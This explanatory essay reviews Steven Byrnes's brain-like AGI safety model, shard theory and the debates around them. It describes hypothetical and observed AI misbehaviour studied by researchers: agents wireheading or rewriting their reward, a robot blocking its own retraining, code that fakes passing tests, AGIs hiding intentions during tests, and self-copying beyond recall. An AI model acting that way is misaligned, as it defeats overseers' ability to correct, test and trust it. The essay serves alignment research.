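An agent will want reward only if it has a concept of reward and credit assignment has attached positive valence to that concept. Otherwise, it will want whatever it was thinking about when rewards arrived, such as cake. Thought Assessors judge plans by what they have learned so far, even when the person knows that the actual reward would be different. Byrnes, for example, has never taken cocaine. He is sure that it would produce intense feelings, but the idea of taking it leaves him mostly indifferent, because his Thought Assessors learn little from neuroscience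 papers.

Seeking the reward signal directly is known as wireheading, after experiments in which rats pressed a lever to send current into their own brains. In a 1958 experiment, rats pressed the lever for 24 hours without stopping to eat or rest, until they collapsed. Byrnes thinks that most people have a weak drive to wirehead, since they want to feel good but care about other things too. An AGI with this drive could be dangerous because, before enjoying its reward, it would have reason to make sure that no one could switch it off.

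The threat of wireheading also explains why Byrnes keeps the Thought Assessors separate from the Thought Generator. When a reader asked why a brain would need both, since the Generator already gets feedback, Byrnes answered that the Assessors estimate how good a thought is while the Generator looks for thoughts that score well, and these aims conflict. If the Generator's learning rule could also adjust the Assessors, it would quickly make them give every thought an infinite score. Byrnes says that a theory of the brain has to explain why this doesn't happen to everyone "within five minutes of birth".

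Separate training removes that shortcut, but others remain. People can influence their Assessors by choosing what to think about, and Byrnes counts motivated reasoning as an example. This influence is limited. When a boss once yelled at Byrnes, his Assessors made him cry even though he badly wanted not to. An AGI, however, might be able to edit its Assessors directly.

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, made a similar argument about artificial systems in his July 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. In his example, someone eats pizza with friends, and the reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as "The pizza shop is nearby". Few of these thoughts are about reward. Turner summarizes this as "reward chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". An agent that earns a lot of reward is a reward optimizer in his sense only if it would reliably choose reward without completing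 the task over completing the task without reward.

Turner quotes Byrnes's remark that experts "sloppily talk" as if these agents plan to maximize future reward. Turner thinks that many experts really believe this, as he did after a doctorate on the subject. He also concedes that if people had to choose between pizza and the pleasure it gives, most would choose the pleasure. This suggests that feeling good is a stronger motive than his main example implies, though he doesn't think pleasure and the brain's reward signal are the same thing.

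Turner's argument is about agents that learn behavior directly from reward, without planning through a model of the world. He later added a note clarifying this, and critics have objected that human brains don't fit that description. Byrnes's agent does plan, so the argument for it is different and rests on its use of learned predictors to judge plans. An agent that instead searched for plans with the highest score on the actual reward function would be trying to get reward.

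Language models have a different architecture, and they learn a great deal about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins, so the later training can reinforce thoughts about reward. Turner acknowledged by 2025 that this undermined one of his arguments, which assumed that an agent would form other goals before it knew what reward was. Partly for this reason, he came to see reward optimizers as more likely than he had in 2022, but he still predicts that reinforcement learning won't produce one spontaneously. In an experiment he cites, Anthropic tried to nudge its model Claude toward rewriting its own reward function, and Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. Models much more often game a task, for example by hardcoding the answers to a program's tests, but that doesn't show that they want reward for its own sake. Turner's original argument may still hold for people, who come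 to value their friends long before they learn that the brain has a reward system.

### Shards

Turner and Quintin Pope developed these ideas into shard theory, which they presented in a September 2022 essay. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Berkeley center where Turner was a postdoc, gives the example of someone rewarded by a friend's smile. Credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that came before the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or telling a joke. The result is a shard, a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in similar situations. *Shard Theory*, an overview whose author thanks Byrnes and Turner for feedback, describes a research program that applies the same reasoning to humans and AI systems.

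Byrnes's model has much in common with this theory. In both, innate rewards attach value to learned concepts such as justice or cake through experience, and the agent then pursues those concepts.

Shard theory and Byrnes's model differ in how they settle a conflict between desires. In shard theory, shards bid for and against plans, so a juice shard favors plans that the agent expects to end in juice. A reader noted that this resembles the lamprey's competing brain regions, which Byrnes accepts as only part of the story. In his model, a single valence signal determines whether a thought stays. When someone asked him whether craving chocolate and resolving not to eat it came from two separate value systems, he said that both depend on the same reward function. The thought "I'm gonna go to the gym so that I can get ripped" has an unpleasant part and an attractive part, and its valence reflects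 both.

This difference is partly one of vocabulary, because learned concepts that raise or lower valence behave much like bidders. But the theories differ on whether innate circuits can intervene during a decision. In the Dead Sea salt experiment, rats approached a lever that had only ever brought them a disgusting taste, so past reward would not have formed a shard in favor of it. In Byrnes's model, the Steering Subsystem can supply the missing approval on the spot. A shard theorist would have to add something like an innate reflex or a way for bodily needs to change the bids.

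Shard theory also doesn't explain how shards develop from simple reflexes into something that negotiates like a rational agent. One reader complained about this, and Turner agreed that the gap was substantial. Byrnes's ladder of increasingly real thoughts is at least a sketch of how a reaction to cake could grow into a plan for getting it.

### How long a value lasts

The theories also differ in how much they expect later rewards to change an agent's values. In Turner's *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), developers first train a robot on general data and on recordings of people, then reward it for approaching diamonds. It forms a diamond shard, which grows stronger as the robot finds diamonds at the end of mazes and chess games. It also picks up a weak shard for reward. Eventually the robot understands its own training well enough to see that further updates could make it care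 less about diamonds, and it prevents them. (It also kills everyone, which Turner allows because the exercise is only about getting an AI to value a chosen thing.)

Byrnes puts more emphasis on how goals keep changing. Rewards retrain the Thought Assessors throughout life, so a few stale slices could end the craving for prinsesstårta. The Steering Subsystem can also change within moments what seems worth doing, as happens with nausea. But he too expects that a capable agent might try to protect its current goals by sabotaging credit assignment. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes the states an agent tries to bring about from the measures of success that shape its learning. An agent whose training ends before it is deployed acts only on the goals it already has. People keep learning while they act, so whether someone pursues reward can change over a lifetime.

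### How good the reward has to be

In the comments on *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, the researcher John Wentworth argued that human mistakes would ruin the plan. If trainers sometimes reward the robot for approaching convincing fakes, a shard for things that look like diamonds to people will earn more reward than a shard for real diamonds. Turner replied that when the rewards began, the robot would already have a concept of diamonds but would know nothing about how its trainers gave out rewards. He expected somewhat worse labels to produce a somewhat weaker diamond shard. Pope expected a mixture of shards for slightly different ideas of a diamond. Wentworth answered that imperfect versions of a goal often fail in the same circumstances, so a mixture might not help, but neither side had an experiment to settle the disagreement.

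Turner also argued there, and in a later essay on "nonrobust" decision-influences, that an agent's values don't have to judge every imaginable plan correctly. He wrote that "A diamond-shard will not try to find adversarial inputs to itself." An agent that wants diamonds has no reason to look for a plan that merely fools it into expecting diamonds. Byrnes's model gives less reason to expect that an agent will avoid such plans, because its Thought Generator learns to produce whatever thoughts get high valence. Byrnes describes the Thought Generator's relationship with the Thought Assessors as adversarial in a sense. Motivated reasoning suggests that pressure to fool the Thought Assessors exists in people, though it doesn't show how strong that pressure would be in an AGI.

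Pope and Turner think evolution supplied a general learning algorithm and some nudges toward things like friendship and food. Byrnes thinks the details of the innate reward matter a great deal. He suggests that a sociopath's seemingly impulsive acts may sometimes reflect different preferences, or a different reward function. He also agreed with a reader who attributed much of the variation in human personality to differences in how heavily people's Steering Subsystems weight various rewards. Heritability alone can't show who is right. A reader objected to shard theory on the grounds that political attitudes are partly heritable. The reply was that mathematical ability is too, and that genes could influence both by changing how parts of the brain learn.

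### The hunger striker's ideals

Byrnes holds that even a hunger striker's desire for freedom comes from innate drives, and he suggests that social instincts are especially important. People have to think about themselves to make vows or limit their own future choices. Such thoughts bring to mind how they look to others, which can arouse pride, whereas long-term planning doesn't strengthen hunger in a similar way.

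In one argument, Byrnes asks why the striker cares about freedom and not about ironing the wrinkles out of dollar bills. If freedom matters because it leads to something else, the same question applies to that other thing. Byrnes argues that eventually something must simply feel good or bad, but that something could be a learned value. He says that social drives and his circumstances led him to think it was good to act with integrity, and that he now feels some motivation to do so even when he is certain nobody would catch him if he didn't. Innate drives may explain how he came to value integrity, but he no longer needs a further reward to care about it. Another commenter under *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* accepted innate drives as a starting point but doubted that they account for everything people value.

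Byrnes also points to MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. If its reward were always zero, it would make random moves forever and never start fighting for justice. This is a good argument about programs that get all their motivation from reward, but it is weaker against systems that also learn by imitation, like Turner's robot, which approaches diamonds before it has ever been rewarded for it. Byrnes can answer that in a brain, the thought of copying someone also needs positive valence to last, but this answer assumes his model is right.

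Byrnes's weakest argument is his appeal to Hume, who held that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. Byrnes concludes from this that a cortex that only learned to predict its sensory inputs could never acquire motives. But Hume's claim is about logical inference, and whether a predictive system can come to act as if it had goals depends on how the system works. Byrnes acknowledges that not everyone accepts Hume's claim.

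The biological evidence is more useful. Researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control aggression, and others that control parenting and sociability. Animals that lose their neocortex early in life still play with one another. So kind behavior can have innate roots, as hostile behavior can. But a prisoner refusing food for a cause is very different from a mouse caring for its pups, and no one has traced the circuits that would connect the two. Byrnes admits he doesn't know which innate circuits make him want to do a silly dance in front of a mirror.

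## How would one align an AGI built this way?

The programmers of a brain-like AGI would write its Steering Subsystem, and the AGI would learn nearly everything else. They would therefore influence its goals mostly through its reward function, which is a small piece of code, and its training environment. Aligning the AGI means choosing both so that it tries to do what they intended. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes writes that nobody knows what code to use, and that the wrong code would make the AGI "callously indifferent to human welfare".

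In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes uses the board-game program AlphaZero to show how much the reward function matters. The program learns to win at Othello if it is rewarded for wins, and to lose if it is rewarded for losses, which amounts to mastering a different game.

### Two ways to miss

Sometimes the reward function rewards behavior the programmers don't want. Suppose they reward an AI for writing code that passes a set of tests, and the AI replaces the tests with a line that always reports success. Researchers call this specification gaming, or outer misalignment.

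Even if the reward function is right, the valence guess can generalize wrongly, which researchers call goal misgeneralization or inner misalignment. Thought Assessors learn only from past rewards, so their guesses may be badly off for a plan unlike anything the AGI has tried. People would want an AGI because it could invent such plans.

Byrnes sees the same mismatch in people who refuse to try an addictive drug that they would find rewarding. Some people go further and change the reward itself, as when an alcoholic takes disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant. This is sensible from the person's point of view, but if an AGI could edit its reward function in the same way, programmers would find it hard to predict what it would end up wanting.

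Continual learning often corrects a bad guess, because the actual reward arrives after the AGI carries out the plan, but for some plans this is too late. An AGI that has copied itself onto the internet may be impossible to recall, and one that has edited its reward function no longer receives the signal that would have corrected the guess.

### Too much learning or too little

Further learning also has a drawback, because each update fits the AGI's desires more closely to the reward function as written, including its loopholes. If human approval is part of the reward, an AGI might eventually learn to kidnap people's families to get their approval. In a 2025 essay, Byrnes calls this over-sculpting.

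Programmers could instead stop the updates early, but this would risk under-sculpting. The AGI's desires would depend on the order in which it learned things, and might give it no clear guidance in new situations. Byrnes thinks freezing all desires at a fixed time is too crude. Pausing only certain updates in certain situations might work better, but he has no complete solution.

Byrnes thinks human compassion already works partly through rewards triggered by thoughts. He imagines a button that would hurt aliens too far away ever to affect him. Pressing it would still feel bad, because thinking about the aliens' suffering would trigger a negative reward as real as the pain of a stubbed toe. An AGI in a laboratory might similarly have a chance to harm people undetected. If its reward function responds only to what its overseers notice, it will get no negative reward for the harm, and training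 will gradually teach it to take such chances.

### Choosing the Thought Assessors

Byrnes's series describes two ways to build a safer AGI. In the one he calls "controlled AGI", designers decide what the AGI should want and choose its Thought Assessors accordingly. They would remove the Assessors that predict goosebumps and cortisol. Some of the new Assessors would cover safety, for example by estimating whether a plan involves deceiving anyone or tampering with the AGI's own learning. Others would cover the task, such as designing a better solar panel. A third category, which Byrnes calls "ersatz interpretability", might include 30,000 Assessors, one for each word in the dictionary. These would give programmers a rough idea of what the AGI was thinking about, without affecting its decisions.

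The Steering Subsystem would then have to combine the safety and task scores into a valence. Adding them up would be dangerous, because a plan with two safety scores of −5 and a task score of +100 would total +90, and the AGI would go ahead with it. Byrnes suggests a formula with diminishing returns, perhaps with a minimum for each score. If every safety score had to be at least 0, the AGI would reject this plan however good the solar panel was.

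In 2021 Byrnes outlined a similar scheme for an AGI that makes paperclips. The AGI would judge each plan by how many paperclips would result and by how well the plan fits the idea that "the humans will remain in control". The second test applies to every stage of the plan, so the AGI couldn't pass it by seizing power and handing it back later.

The Assessors would also need training signals. Byrnes suggests showing the AGI YouTube videos that people have labeled, then freezing the Assessors before the AGI starts work. The designers want the AGI to dislike being deceptive itself, but a video of Alice deceiving Bob might teach it to dislike all deception, including between other people, and it might take control of people to stop them from deceiving each other. Byrnes calls this the first-person problem. Human social instincts seem to solve it, since someone whose friends all wear green lipstick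 may start wanting to wear it too, but nobody knows how to reproduce those instincts in code. The alternative is to let the AGI act and have people label its actions, which is risky and still doesn't distinguish lying from getting caught lying.

Even an Assessor that learned the intended concept could lead to a bad outcome. An AGI might want "human flourishing", but that concept is only a loose bundle of associations in its world-model, so no real future would match it perfectly. A powerful AGI looking for the closest match might prevent society from ever changing, or replace people with an endless game of The Sims.

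Byrnes is cautiously optimistic that a simple monitor could detect when a concept was breaking down, perhaps by checking whether Assessors that usually agree diverge. He doesn't know what the AGI should do then. It could treat every doubtful plan as bad, but this might leave it unable to do anything. Its programmers would probably make it less cautious until it became useful, and the remaining caution might not be enough. Byrnes describes himself as "a bit stumped" and says he holds his opinions on this route more lightly than any others in the series.

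### Copying compassion

The other route, "social-instinct AGI", would copy the innate circuits behind human kindness. Its main attraction is that people show some reward function can lead to compassion. But the designers would face the same problem that genes face with debt, because innate code would have to react when the AGI thought about someone suffering, a concept it had learned.

Byrnes has a hypothesis about how the brain does this. Crude detectors in the brainstem respond to human faces, voices and touch. When they fire, they train a predictor to recognize the cortical activity that accompanies another person's presence. When nobody is there, the predictor stops learning but still receives input from the cortex, so it can respond to the thought of an absent friend. If it kept learning while the person was alone, it would learn not to respond to thoughts of absent friends, and the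 compassion would fade.

Byrnes explains the advantage with a simpler case, the fear of spiders. Genes can build a detector for a large spider in view, but not for one that has crawled behind the sofa. If people felt bad only when they saw a spider, they would learn to close their eyes. A predictor that generalizes from the visible spider to the hidden one can keep the bad feeling going until the spider is gone.

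Byrnes calls his work on these circuits "armchair hypothesizing" that needs experiments and data on the brain's wiring. He thinks people with extremely strong or weak innate drives tend to have serious psychological problems, so even a correct copy of the circuits might need careful tuning. Designers would have to find the right settings by trial and error, and an AGI that behaved well in tests might feel compassion for other AIs but not for people. Byrnes also allows that kindness may develop only in someone who grows up with a human body, in a human community and at human speed, which would make this approach impractical even if the circuits were known.

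### Why testing may stop working

Developers usually run an agent, look for bad behavior, change the reward function and train it again. This works while they can see the failures and undo the damage. Byrnes expects it to fail once an agent is capable enough to hide its intentions and cause irreversible harm.

Byrnes starts from instrumental convergence, the idea that money, power and freedom from interference help with almost any goal about the future. An AGI with such goals would have reason to behave well during tests and wait for a chance to act when nobody could stop it. Byrnes thinks it could tell tests from the real world, and notes that language models already show some awareness of being tested. He doesn't think every possible motivation leads to power-seeking. But an AGI with no goals about the future would get little done, and a less cautious company's AGI would soon outcompete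 it.

A reader argued that customers wouldn't buy unsafe AI, so companies would have years to learn from failures before superintelligence arrived. That would help with flaws customers can see, but much less with an AGI that behaves well only as long as it has to.

Some people hope that interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, will make it possible to read an AGI's intentions directly. Byrnes supports using it as part of a plan, but gives four reasons not to rely on it alone:

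- Some of what the AGI knows may resist explanation, like the thousands of unspoken tricks a charismatic salesperson uses.
- Its world-model would have millions of entries, so a method that needs careful study of each one would not be enough.
- It would keep learning, so any analysis would go out of date.
- A company that kept pausing its AGI to analyze it would lose to a competitor that let its own run at full speed.

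In the comments on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes adds that detecting a deceptive plan wouldn't show how to fix the AGI. Retraining it the same way would probably produce the same result, and penalizing it whenever the detector fired would teach it to hide its thoughts.

Another reader pointed out that the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's Steering Subsystem doesn't understand chess. Similarly, people might not need to understand an AGI's thoughts if they could train Thought Assessors to predict outcomes that people do understand. This is a good objection, because the scorecard exists so that simple circuits can evaluate thoughts without interpreting them. But the Assessors would need accurate training signals, and the Thought Generator would still search for thoughts that scored well.

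### Designing the reward

In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes argues that very few researchers work on designing reward functions, which he considers the most important part of the problem. He estimates that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning spends a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximize it. He finds a similar imbalance in neuroscience, where researchers who work on AI study how the cortex and striatum learn from rewards but mostly ignore the innate circuits that produce them. He thinks the proposals of Yann LeCun, Jeff Hawkins, and David Silver and Richard Sutton would fail, but gives them credit for having proposals at all.

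One idea in a companion "starter pack" for the field is to let an AGI's reward depend partly on its thoughts, as a brain's does. Byrnes calls rewards that ignore thoughts "behaviorist". A behaviorist penalty for lying is in effect a penalty for getting caught, because undetected lies go unpunished. He thinks human social drives, including the one behind pride, avoid this problem by using learned predictors to detect thoughts.

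This idea is hard to reconcile with Byrnes's warning that penalizing an AGI's thoughts teaches it to hide them. In his model of compassion, the predictor learns only from real encounters, so a person can't easily retrain it by imagining things. But people still engage in motivated reasoning, and an AGI might be better at it.

Another reader suggested searching for good reward functions automatically by letting agents interact in simulations. Byrnes replied that a search is useless if every reward function it can reach produces a dangerous AGI. He called one such set of options "a 100-dimensional snake pit." He thinks researchers first need enough theory to find a set that contains some good reward functions.

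### Kind people and cooperative chatbots

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes argues that without a technical breakthrough, a brain-like superintelligence would lie, cheat and steal whenever doing so benefited it. The obvious objection is that most people and most language models don't behave like this.

Byrnes thinks only two explanations work in practice for how an AI could found companies or invent new sciences. The AI may search for actions that bring about a future it wants, which he calls consequentialism, or it may imitate people who already have the skill. An AI that searches this way picks whatever works, so an innocent goal such as making someone happy could lead it to drug that person by force. Imitation is safer because most of the people the AI copies are not ruthless.

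Byrnes accepts that people are both consequentialist and often kind, and he attributes the kindness to social instincts that evolution gave them. One critic doubted that kindness needs such a specific mechanism. The critic argued that people evolved to be good allies because others could detect and punish false friends, that developers could put AI under similar pressure, and that monitoring would improve along with AI's abilities. Byrnes answered that evolution could change the human reward function itself, whereas developers usually write an AI's reward function and then leave it unchanged. He also doubted that deception takes much mental effort, since people easily switch between talking about a television character and the actor who plays the part.

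Byrnes argues that language models' good behavior and their limits both come from imitation. He thinks nearly all their abilities come from pretraining, in which they learn to predict human-written text. Several readers replied that developers now use much more reinforcement learning after pretraining. *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* describes this later training as a "thin layer" of consequentialism.

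When a reader asked what would change his mind, Byrnes said that what mattered was whether reinforcement learning had made the influence of pretraining irrelevant, not how much computing power it used. He would "definitely" be confused if a company trained an AI by reinforcement learning alone, with no pretraining, and it wasn't a sociopath. He would "probably" be confused if an AI remained well behaved after its written reasoning had stopped resembling any language. Both are real tests of his view, but developers have little reason to run the first because pretraining is so useful.

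Another commenter thought it more likely than not that a language model could keep a good character while it continued to learn, if developers also kept training its character. The commenter compared this to how people interpret new experiences in light of their existing values. Byrnes replied that character training works because people who promise to be honest usually are, at least in the text that models learn from. If everyone who wrote "I'm gonna be honest" then lied, the same training would produce a dishonest model. He expects the method to weaken as a model's learning takes it further from human text. Neither could point to a system that had learned this way for long enough to test the argument.

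### The sealed box and the new proofs

Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. He believes that today's designs could not develop new sciences and technologies there without help, the way people have since 30,000 BC.

One difficulty is that the models described in Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* do not keep learning after release. To update one, developers have to retrain it on the old material along with the new. The models could leave each other notes, but Byrnes doubts that this would be enough. He imagines a long line of capable people trying to invent linear algebra, each with one hour to work. However good the notes were, nobody would have time to learn the existing ideas and add to them.

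If the models could learn continually, they would need a standard for deciding which new ideas to keep. Byrnes argues that this standard would act as an objective and gradually outweigh everything the models had learned from people, bringing back the danger of ruthlessness.

Recent results in mathematics make part of his argument harder to defend. In February 2026, the First Proof challenge gave entrants a week to have AI models solve ten research-level problems (Quanta Magazine, *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, 2026). That November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP conjecture. The problem had been open since the late 1970s. In *VP ≠ VNP* (November 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called the result "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year".

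Byrnes had written in January that language models "can't really 'figure things out' beyond the human distribution" in the way that human societies can. The claim no longer holds without that last qualification, because the AI systems proved something that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than four decades. The proofs don't settle the question of the sealed box, because people had posed the problem and defined its terms, and proving a conjecture is a narrower achievement than building a new field over centuries. They also don't show how much of the ability came from imitation and how much from reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning was essential, Byrnes was wrong about where the models' abilities come from, and their behavior becomes better evidence about whether such training makes an AI ruthless.

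In *My AGI safety research*, published on December 4, Byrnes (2026) still holds that the cortex's learning algorithm is different from language models and more powerful. He says he copied that part of the review from the previous year with minor updates, so it confirms that his position hasn't changed but doesn't explain how that position fits with the proofs.
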